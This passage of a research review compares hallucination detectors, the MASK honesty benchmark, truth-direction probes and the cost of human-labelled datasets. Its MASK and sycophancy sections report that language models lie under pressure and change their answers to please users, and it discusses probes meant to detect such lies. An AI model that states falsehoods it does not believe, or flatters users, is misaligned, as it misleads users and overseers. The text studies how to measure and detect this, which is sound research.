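| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

MIND and SAPLMA performed best. The full results cover eight types of task and four models, for 32 combinations. MIND came first in 13 of them, and SAPLMA and PRISM in five each. No detector reached 0.70 on summaries for any model. Semantic entropy, one of the best-known methods, did poorly nearly everywhere, though each detector had only five sampled answers.

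The ranking of detectors changes more on some tasks than on others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking on question answering has a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.88 with the rankings on RAGTruth, summaries, mathematics and tool use. The correlation is only 0.38 for science problems and multilingual questions, and 0.20 for code. EigenScore, which measures how consistent the activations are across repeated answers, ranks fourteenth on question answering and first on code. Changing the model affects the ranking less, at least on question answering, where the rankings for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have a correlation of 0.88.

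The weaker scores may be too high. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.50, although many are barely above it. Useless detectors should score below 0.50 about half the time. This suggests that Li and colleagues subtracted any score under 0.50 from 1. If so, a reported 0.53 could really be 0.47.

Li and colleagues also trained each probe separately for each dataset, using 60% of its examples. Their results show that SAPLMA's design works on many kinds of task if labelled examples of each are available, but not how a probe trained on trivia would do on summaries.

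### Moving a trained detector to new data

Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and SAPLMA's fell from 0.75 to 0.55. ReDeEP doesn't train on labels in the same way, but its settings need adjusting for each dataset. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

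The drop from 0.80 overstates how much the probes' ability to detect hallucinations declined, because they reached that score partly through the task shortcut. In a separate test within RAGTruth, linear probes trained and tested on the same task scored only 0.56 to 0.60. The probes' failure on SQuAD is therefore weak evidence about how a good probe would perform.

Preiß's (2025) master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, also found that detectors did worse outside the benchmark they were trained on. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether answers contained false facts, and classifiers used its internal layers to predict when its judgement was wrong. The data came from HaluEval, TruthfulQA and ReFact, a set of forum answers about science with altered details. The classifiers' average F1 was about 0.72 on the benchmark used for training and 0.44 on the others. A classifier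 trained on HaluEval, for instance, scored 0.79 there, 0.52 on ReFact and 0.42 on TruthfulQA.

F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common the errors are. If half the examples were errors, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67, so some of the scores on the same benchmark used for training may be less impressive than they look. Training on ReFact failed completely in nine of ten runs, so the results for it come from a single run. Training on two benchmarks in turn slightly helped one version of the classifier, raising its average score on benchmarks not used in the final round of training from 0.43 to 0.47, but hurt the other version.

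Newer designs have not solved the problem. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Both the new method and an ordinary linear probe did poorly, which the paper attributes to differences in answer format and type of error. Results were better in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, which trained SAPLMA on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. SAPLMA's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinations and for correct answers, ranged from 56 when MMLU was held out to 74 when TriviaQA was. Adding a check on whether the model's answers were logically consistent with its own judgements of them raised the range to 59–78. Scores may have been highest on TriviaQA because the training data included the similar NQ-Open.

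### Detectors that do transfer

Detectors transfer well from one model's writing to another's. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B once on that model's own text and once on text from Llama-3.1-8B, and the two versions scored within 0.02 of each other. Rathmayr and colleagues left the text of each of RAGTruth's six writing models out of the training data in turn and estimate that this lowers the score by at most about 0.02. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a detector trained on GPT-4o mini's mathematics answers also worked on answers from Claude and Qwen models, but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

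Performance is less even on a new dataset. Rathmayr and colleagues applied their RAGTruth probes to HaluEval without further training. Depending on the observer, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, all well above chance. The lower scores on summaries are surprising because RAGTruth includes summaries but no dialogue.

Answer length may partly explain the question-answering result. HaluEval's wrong answers are about five times as long as its correct ones, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's questions, so a probe trained on one dataset could do better on the other by associating long answers with hallucination. Length explains little of the probe's success on RAGTruth, because its AUROC falls only from 0.89 to 0.88 when the comparison is limited to responses of similar length. Rathmayr and colleagues don't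 report the same check for HaluEval.

Two studies in specialised fields also found good transfer. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) trained a detector on questions about clinical trials, where its AUROC was 0.95. The detector then scored 0.96 on paragraphs about diseases. However, the second dataset was synthetic, so the result could reflect artificial errors that are easy to spot.

*HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors that a language model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The detector caught all 20, but with so few errors, its true detection rate could be as low as 83%. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, roughly 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in fourteen was right. This is still some of the best evidence that training on planted errors can help detectors find natural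 ones, although these were reviewers' mistakes rather than a chatbot's.

A detector can also rank answers well on new data and still flag the wrong number of them. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.76 on RAGTruth as a whole but only about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained hallucinations. Much of this drop occurs because hallucinations are rarer in those responses. A detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 15% of correct answers would have an F1 of 0.77 if 35% of answers were hallucinations, and 0.51 if 10% were. Anyone who installs such a detector needs some labelled examples from their own data to choose a cut-off.

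### Telling the explanations apart

A detector may fail on new data because it relied on an artefact of the old dataset, such as answer length. It may also have learned to recognise one kind of error, while "hallucination" means a different kind in the new dataset. Or it may have learned patterns that hold in only one subject.

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) used a simple rule that, given a correct and a false answer, picks the one closer in meaning to the question. The rule was right for 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs, depending on the software that measured similarity. It was right only 69% to 78% of the time on 212 questions for which a person had written false answers from memory.

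Marín suggests that the rule does well on HaluEval because a model told to write something false leaves traces in the text. But the rule did about as well on false answers that Claude wrote on request to the 212 questions (73% to 76%) as on the human ones. Length is a more likely explanation, since Marín kept the human answers within 20% of the length of the correct ones.

A detector based on an answer's similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.94 on HaluEval but 0.37 on TruthfulQA, where false answers tend to be closer to the question than true ones. A detector that learned the HaluEval pattern would be wrong more often than right on TruthfulQA. The kind of error may explain this difference, since HaluEval's false answers contradict a supplied text while TruthfulQA's repeat popular myths. But the two datasets' answers also differ in writing style, so the result could instead be an artefact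 of how they were written.

Differences in subject alone can't explain all the failures. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained and tested detectors on four medical datasets. The table shows the scores for one model, BioMistral-7B. A score of about 0.5 appears to be chance.

| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, artificial | PubMedQA, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
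| MedQA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA, artificial | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA, labelled | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Detectors transferred fairly well between the two versions of PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. They failed when moved from PubMedQA to MedMCQA and MedQA, which consist of exam questions. All four datasets are about medicine, so the format of the questions or the kind of error must matter as well.

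To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to change one thing at a time. One model would write all the answers freely, and researchers would label them under the same rules, keeping the amount of training data and the answer format fixed. They would then run three tests for which the explanations predict different results.

| If the cause is | Same data, artefact removed | New subject, same kind of error | Same subject, new kind of error |
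|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset artefact | Score falls | Depends on whether the new data share the artefact | Depends on whether the new data share the artefact |
| Different kinds of error | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |
| Overfitting to one subject | Score holds | Score falls | Score holds |

Nobody seems to have run all three tests on the same detector. The first takes little work, and Dubanowska and colleagues recommend a version of it, in which every new detector is compared with a plain linear probe and a naive rule based on features of the dataset. If the tests point to an artefact, researchers need better data. If they point to overfitting, researchers need to train on more subjects. But if the errors really are different in kind, a single general detector may be the wrong goal. Dubanowska and colleagues lean towards this last view and suggest building detectors for narrow,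 clearly defined problems, such as whether a model knows a particular person or place.

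## Do findings about honesty and internal signs of truth carry over between datasets?

Hallucination detectors try to flag wrong answers, but a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. Suppose a model works as a guide for a museum that opened in 1951 and has been told to make the building sound older.

| The model believes | The model says | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1951 | Right | Honest |
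| 1931 | 1931 | Wrong | Honest |
| 1951 | 1931 | Wrong | Lie |
| 1931 | 1951 | Right | Lie |

An accuracy test gives the second and third rows the same score. A model can also become more accurate by learning more facts and still be just as likely to lie. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often confuse accuracy with honesty, and cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models give accurate information.

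### How MASK tests for lies

The MASK benchmark compares what a model states under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For yes-or-no propositions, the neutral questions include two about related details, and the model counts as having a belief only if those answers agree as well. An LLM judge identifies which version of the proposition each response asserts, and a program compares the results.

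The ten models in the paper's main table lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. No single type of scenario accounted for most of the lies. These rates don't describe ordinary use. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models.

To check that MASK measures lying, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o after each response whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. GPT-4o lied often, which makes this result less impressive. If it was evasive or had no clear belief about as often as other models, answering "yes" every time would have matched roughly 60% to 70% of the labels.

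The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model also gets credit when it evades the question or has no stable belief. A model that refused every pressure prompt would score 100. Scale Labs reports that evasions and cases without a stable belief make up about 25% to 35% of all responses. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95.3, but it probably stated its belief under pressure in only 60% to 70% of examples.

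This rule complicates the finding that larger models are less honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the belief checks more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies. Suppose two models contradict 40% of the beliefs they hold. If the smaller one has a clear belief in 60% of examples and the larger one in 90%, their lie rates will be 24% and 36%, although they are equally honest about the beliefs they hold. Other versions of the honesty score also correlated negatively with size, but slightly less strongly. In a post about the paper, Ren and colleagues wrote that they were confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, not that it gets worse.

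### Later honesty results

Results from newer models complicate even the modest version of that claim. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent project, tested seven models released after the paper. Accuracy still rose with computing power. Most of the new models also fitted the negative honesty trend, but two were far more honest than it predicted and ranked at or near the top for accuracy. Scores on the leaderboard now range from 42.4 to 96.3, probably more because of how companies train their models than because of model size. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying on MASK.

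xAI has also used MASK to decide whether a model is safe to release, which asks much more of it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company set a limit of 50% dishonest responses and about a week later announced Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that people would use the model mainly for programming, so the result was not a serious concern. That is an argument about external validity, and it's half right. Pressure to write a misleading press statement says little about programming, but for the same reason a good MASK score wouldn't show that a programming agent reports failed tests truthfully. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a variant called MASK-Rectified, whose scores readers shouldn't assume are comparable with the originals.

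Some methods for making models more honest carry over to MASK. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) added an "honesty" vector, built from other scenarios, to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B as it generated text. The model's MASK score rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the steering method. Gains were largest for well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for statistics. Part of the gain may be extra evasion, because the starting score is close to the model's 51.9 on the leaderboard, where evasions count as honest, and so was probably calculated the same way.

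A low lie rate can also come from a damaged model. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) halved the lie rates of two reasoning models on MASK items held out of training, although other MASK items made up 13% to 18% of the training data. Another variant of the method gave one model a low lie rate, but that model never finished its reasoning in 32% of its responses under pressure, and it answered a question it had made up in about 10% of its replies.

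Other honesty datasets also have label problems. *Did you lie?* (2026) audited one set from Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors. In this set, models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and a wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie if the model gave the right one when asked neutrally. The automated audit disputed the answer marked correct in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies, so many of the "lies" may be correct answers to questions with a wrong answer key.

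### Finding a truth direction

Probes are another way to infer what a model believes. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. A truth direction is a line through the space of those lists, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simple method to find one. They ran true and false statements through a LLaMA-2 model and recorded the activations at a single layer, over the full stop that ends each statement. After centring the data, they subtracted the average for false statements, μ⁻, from the average for true ones, μ⁺:

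θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻  p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is a new statement's activations, and σ turns the result into a probability. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 0.5) for true statements and (−1, −0.5) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 1). A new statement at (0.8, −0.4) gets 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the probe classifies it as true. Other researchers often use logistic regression, which fits θ to separate the labelled examples as well as possible.

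A probe could in principle construct a direction that separates true from false statements out of noise. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. For statements about animals, probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on the random network, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The signal therefore comes from training, though this doesn't show that it is a signal of truth.

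### The early claim and its simple statements

Marks and Tegmark's main evidence was that probes worked on statements unlike those they were trained on. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". Probes transferred better between datasets in larger models.

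Nearly all the training statements followed fixed templates about cities or numbers. The researchers chose them to cover facts the models had surely learned. They also tested the probes on three messier collections of factual claims, but they acknowledge that they cannot use simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

They did more to rule out another explanation, that the probes detect likely text. A negated statement can be likely but false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements, so the truth probes must have used something else.

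Their causal experiment is less convincing. They added a direction to the model's activations for false translations and measured how far its verdict moved towards "true", where 1 means it became as confident as it is for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, but the direction derived from likely text still scored 0.70. They ran the test only on translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so the test can't distinguish the two well.

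### What the wording alone can predict

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) tested how much of the truth probes' success was possible without a language model. Its baseline classifier used only the letters and words in each statement. The classifier was near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets but reached 97% to 99% accuracy on the number comparisons, because a statement that starts "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. A probe trained and tested on those comparisons therefore reveals very little about the model.

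The transfer results hold up much better.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 50% | 96–99% |

Garg also calculates a probe's gain over the baseline as a share of the largest possible gain. For the first row, this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%.

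This is good evidence that the probes use more than vocabulary, and it supports the 2023 paper where critics might have expected it to fail. But the baseline is fairly easy to beat, because comparisons of numbers share almost no informative words with Spanish translations, so a classifier that uses only words has little to carry over. Beating it also doesn't rule out that the probes use other signals, such as how familiar or widely believed a statement is.

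### Where transfer stops

Later researchers moved further from these templates.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of seven datasets of general-knowledge, reading, biology and mathematics questions, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the main model. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones. Most pairs were below 0.5. The exception was TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which were above 0.7, and probes trained on one also worked well on the other. When the researchers forced the probes to use few activations, most pairs shared less than 15% of them. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also found nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks.

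Calling two probes "orthogonal" because their cosine is below 0.5 may overstate how different they are. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Even if the data varied in only 100 directions, the cosine would usually be within about 0.2 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore suggest that two probes share something, though not enough for one to replace the other.

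Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that whether a probe carries over to other statements can depend on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, its AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means it consistently rated false statements as more likely to be true than true ones, apparently because it had learned whether the city belongs with the country. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so testing only layer 7 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only layer 20.

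The probe directions also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and on several kinds of lying. One set covered sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. In another, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects falsehoods and a true statement counts as the lie.

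| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Simple facts, layers 4–10 | Negated facts | About 0 |
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step sums | Simple, negated and joined facts | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Ying and colleagues | Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
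| Ying and colleagues | Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four. A probe trained on all the datasets together, including the lies, did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe.

The 0.28 is a less serious failure than it looks, because it is partly a result of the labels. In the expectation-inverted set, literally true statements are labelled "lie", so a probe that learned literal truth from that set would rank ordinary statements backwards. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.72, so it seems to have found some of the usual truth signal with the sign flipped.

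The sycophancy result may also have more than one cause. Ying and colleagues counted a lie when a model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise, such as a mathematics PhD, preferred another option. Sometimes the model may have been persuaded. For this reason, MASK excludes prompts that could change a model's belief. Still, chat training seems to make the probes work less well on sycophancy. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before chat training and 0.62 after it.

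### No general signal, or one that narrow data hides?

Azizian and colleagues conclude that the signal separating right answers from wrong ones differs from task to task. On this view, a linear probe can't be a general truth detector, and a detector for contracts needs labelled examples about contracts. Ying and colleagues argue that both general and topic-specific signals exist. A probe trained on one topic uses any signal that separates its examples, including signals that hold only for that topic, so its failure on other topics doesn't prove that no general signal exists.

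The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Marks and Tegmark, and Poulis and colleagues, gave models statements to read, while Azizian and colleagues predicted whether a model's own answers were correct. When a model internally represents its wrong answer as true, the internal sign of truth should look the same as it does for a right answer. To find such mistakes, a probe needs a sign of uncertainty, and uncertainty about arithmetic could easily look different from uncertainty about history. The near-perpendicular probes are therefore better evidence about detecting errors than about detecting lies.

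The strongest evidence for a general truth signal is the good transfer among the five truth types and from number comparisons to translations. There is also a plausible reason for such a signal to exist. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised facts, then learned to separate true from false because this helped it predict what came next. Real text probably has the same pattern, since a reliable encyclopedia is reliable on many subjects.

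The probe trained on all domains is weaker evidence of a shared truth signal than it looks, because Ying and colleagues tested it on new examples from the same domains it had trained on. Suppose truth about cities appears only in a model's first activation, truth about sums only in the second and truth about novels only in the third. A probe that adds the three activations together will be right on all three topics even though the topics share no signal. A probe trained only on cities and sums will do no better than chance on novels.

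Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than probes trained on a single dataset. Adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well. When they left one dataset out of training, performance on that dataset dropped substantially, whichever one it was.

Geometry can't settle the question either. Ying and colleagues report that a modified cosine, which takes account of how the test data vary, predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). For probes w_A and w_B, and test data with covariance Σ, it is

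w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on other data gives nearly the same scores as one trained for the task, it will of course do nearly as well. The result shows that ordinary cosines can understate what two probes share, but it doesn't explain why they share it.

Scale could also explain some of the disagreement. Azizian and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues used models with at most about 9 billion parameters, while Ying and colleagues' main model had 70 billion. Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low standard, but the trend agrees with the one Marks and Tegmark found. If it continues,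 failures in small models may be weak evidence about current ones.

### What would decide between them

The most useful experiment would train a probe on many kinds of statement, test it on a kind it had never seen, and repeat this with more training domains each time. If a general signal exists, performance on the unseen domain should keep rising towards that of a specialised probe; otherwise it should level off well below. Azizian and colleagues' version trained on only six datasets. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 diverse datasets transferred robustly. That favours a general signal, provided the test datasets didn't closely resemble any of the training datasets.

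The experiment would also need to confirm that the model has learned the facts. Poulis and colleagues found that even probes trained on three-step arithmetic could do poorly, but they didn't check whether the model could solve the problems. If it couldn't, there was no knowledge for a probe to find. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sensibly checks for this by putting each question to the model five times in its ordinary assistant role and keeping only those it answers consistently and correctly. It then tests whether probes can recover that "default belief" while the model plays a character who contradicts it.

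Each test would need a wording-only baseline like Garg's, especially tests that use Ying and colleagues' truth types. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements for these, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may have introduced misleading patterns.

On present evidence, the second reading seems more likely for plain factual statements in large models. It has much less support for problems that take several steps to solve and for sycophancy, where even probes from models without chat training were only moderately accurate. A practical lie detector would have to work on those harder cases, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a probe trained on very diverse data may miss new kinds of deception.

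## What does an independent human-labelled dataset cost?

Answering many of the open questions about truth probes and hallucination detectors requires new labels. To find out whether a detector works on contracts, for example, someone has to collect answers about contracts and pay people to check them. Researchers publish prices for this work per hour, per claim, per response or per project, so comparing them takes some arithmetic.

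### Published prices

For the FActScore labels, published in 2023, Min and colleagues hired freelance fact-checkers through Upwork at $15 to $25 an hour and gave each a two-hour qualification test. Labelling a biography cost about $4. Each biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model that wrote it, so labelling a fact cost 10 to 15 cents. At that price, labelling the 6,500 biographies that the team scored automatically would have cost about $26,000. To save time, workers checked three biographies of the same person together, and a second worker checked only a tenth of the work.

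For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or a similar subject $25 an hour. Two annotators separately marked the unsupported spans of text in each of 17,790 responses, and a third reviewed the response if the first two differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

RAGTruth's creators did not publish a total labelling cost. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling RAGTruth's question-answering part cost roughly $3,000, compared with $535 for GPT-4o to label the paper's own dataset, PsiloQA. The gap per response is much wider, because the $3,000 covers 5,934 responses (51 cents each) and the $535 covers about 70,000 (less than a cent each).

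The $3,000 also looks too low. At $25 an hour, it pays for 120 hours, which gives each annotator 36 seconds to read a response of about 119 words and mark the errors. If each annotator took two minutes per response, the total would be nearly $10,000.

Harder judgements cost more per hour. For *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) paid an annotation provider $49 an hour for 25 hours, or $4.47 for each of 274 chatbot answers. Five people from a team of ten checked each answer for arguments that the model had added to or dropped from a supplied list.

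*Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a cost of a little over $3,700 for three workers with medical training. Each of them assessed summaries of 100 articles, at 15 to 20 minutes per article. That is about $37 per article if the sum covers only this task, or about $25 per item if it also covers a second task with 50 items.

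Legal expertise can be much cheaper, depending on the country and the question. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. They each spent 15 hours judging whether 800 requests for legal advice contained enough information, which cost 56 cents per request. Checking whether the advice was correct would have taken far longer.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete cost figures. Three professional annotators checked 1,952 claims from chatbot answers about rumours on Japanese social media, using web pages as evidence. The work took 294 hours and cost $14,632, or $7.50 per claim.

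| Item labelled | Published | Hourly rate | People per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, checked on Wikipedia | 2023 | $15–25 | Mostly 1 | $4 |
| Summaries of a medical article | 2023 | $27–49 (implied) | 3 | $25–37 |
| Answer based on supplied passages | 2024 | $25 | 2 | $0.50 (outside estimate) |
| Answer on a controversial topic | 2024 | $49 | 5 | $4.47 |
| Request for legal advice, complete or not | 2026 | $15 | 2 | $0.56 |
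| Single claim, checked on the web | 2026 | $50 (implied) | 3 | $7.50 |

Wages explain only part of these differences. One annotator's verdict on one claim cost about 20 times more in the Japanese project ($2.50) than in FActScore (10 to 15 cents), but the hourly rate was only two to three times higher. The rest of the difference comes from time, since annotators in the Japanese project spent three minutes on each claim and FActScore workers spent less than 40 seconds.

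### Where the money goes

Finding evidence is the part of the work that grows most when Wikipedia doesn't cover the claims. A FActScore worker could check about a hundred facts against one page, because all three biographies described the same person. Niwa and colleagues had no such page, so they used a program to collect about nine candidate pages per claim, and annotators read these in order until they could decide. A claim that no page settles therefore takes longest, and 29% of the claims were labelled "not enough information".

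The work is slower still when people have to do the searching themselves. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 25 annotators to check sentences from recent models using ordinary search engines, which took about 12 minutes per sentence. They give no prices, but at $25 an hour each sentence would cost about $5, more than FActScore paid for a biography of six to ten sentences. The models were told to give as many specific details as possible, so these sentences were probably harder to check than average.

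High search costs also affect what a dataset contains. Niwa and colleagues left out PDF files because long documents would have made labelling too expensive. In law or medicine, the same rule would exclude many of the most important judgments and guidelines.

Prompts also cost money. FACTORY's 39 prompt editors spent about five minutes on each prompt to make sure it had a factual answer that would not change over time. For the 10,156 prompts they kept, that is at least 846 hours, or $21,000 at $25 an hour. For *LexPilot*, undergraduates wrote 800 requests for $560, or 70 cents each.

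Having several people label each item multiplies the labelling cost by the number of people, and they may still disagree. Chang and colleagues' ten annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 on hallucinations, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shaib and colleagues' medical experts reached a similar Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Some of that disagreement comes from unclear labelling rules, which adding annotators will not fix.

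Adjudication, the settling of disagreements between annotators, can require little extra labour. Niwa and colleagues' automatic rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two extra annotators discussed the rest. But the rules achieve this partly by letting one annotator who found evidence overrule two who found none, so a wrong label stands if that one annotator misread the page.

Budgets rarely include upkeep. Of the 85 questions in the Japanese project, 21 have answers that could change within a year, and another 18 could change over a longer period. If claims are spread evenly across questions, rechecking the claims from the first 21 once a year would cost about $3,600. *VeriFact* (2025) avoids some of this upkeep by storing complete web pages with its benchmark, so that later researchers can check claims against the same evidence. However, a model with newer information may then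 be marked down for a correct answer.

New models add a larger upkeep cost. The reference answers in a short-question test such as SimpleQA can be used to grade any model, but a label on a paragraph applies only to that paragraph. FActScore's human labels cover three systems from 2023, so anyone who wants human scores for a current model has to pay for new labels.

### How many responses a comparison needs

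Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one model is more accurate than another in some subject, and a difference of 3 percentage points would matter. The test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two models answer different prompts, the number of responses needed from each is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

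where σ is the standard deviation of the scores (how much they vary from response to response) and δ is the difference to detect. With σ at 25 points and δ at 3, n is about 1,090. A σ of 25 is plausible for biographies, because precision depends so much on how famous the person is.

Testing two models takes 2,180 responses, which cost about $8,700 at $4 each. Repeating the test in eight subjects, to reach a separate conclusion about each, costs about $70,000. A researcher who needs only the average across all eight could divide the original 1,090 responses per model among the subjects and spend about $8,700.

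Giving both models the same prompts lowers the cost. A prompt about an obscure person is hard for both models, so that part of the variation cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If the two models' scores have correlation r, the number of prompts needed falls from n to (1 − r)n.

| Design | Responses per model | One subject | Eight subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, $4 per response | 1,090 | $8,700 | $70,000 |
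| Same prompts, correlation 0.5 | 545 | $4,400 | $35,000 |
| Same prompts, correlation 0.7 | 327 | $2,600 | $21,000 |
| Different prompts, single-labelled at the Japanese price | 1,090 | $63,000 | $500,000 |

The last row uses $2.50 per claim and the Japanese project's average of about 11 claims per response. Labelling each claim three times, as that project did, would bring the total for eight subjects to $1.5 million.

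Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the same prompts wherever possible and works through a similar example, also with a 3-point difference. He calculates that 969 questions are needed, but this is a mistake. With the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9, so about 727 questions are enough.

With FActScore's 183 people and a σ of 25, the smallest difference a researcher could detect with 80% power is about 7 points using different prompts, or 5 using the same prompts with a correlation of 0.5. The required sample grows with the square of precision, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many responses.

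### Why 35 facts are not 35 samples

Counting facts instead of responses can understate the cost, because facts in the same response may not be independent. If they were independent and 60% were correct, a researcher would need only about 4,200 facts per model to detect a 3-point difference. At 35 facts per biography, that is 120 biographies per model, and the whole comparison would cost less than $1,000.

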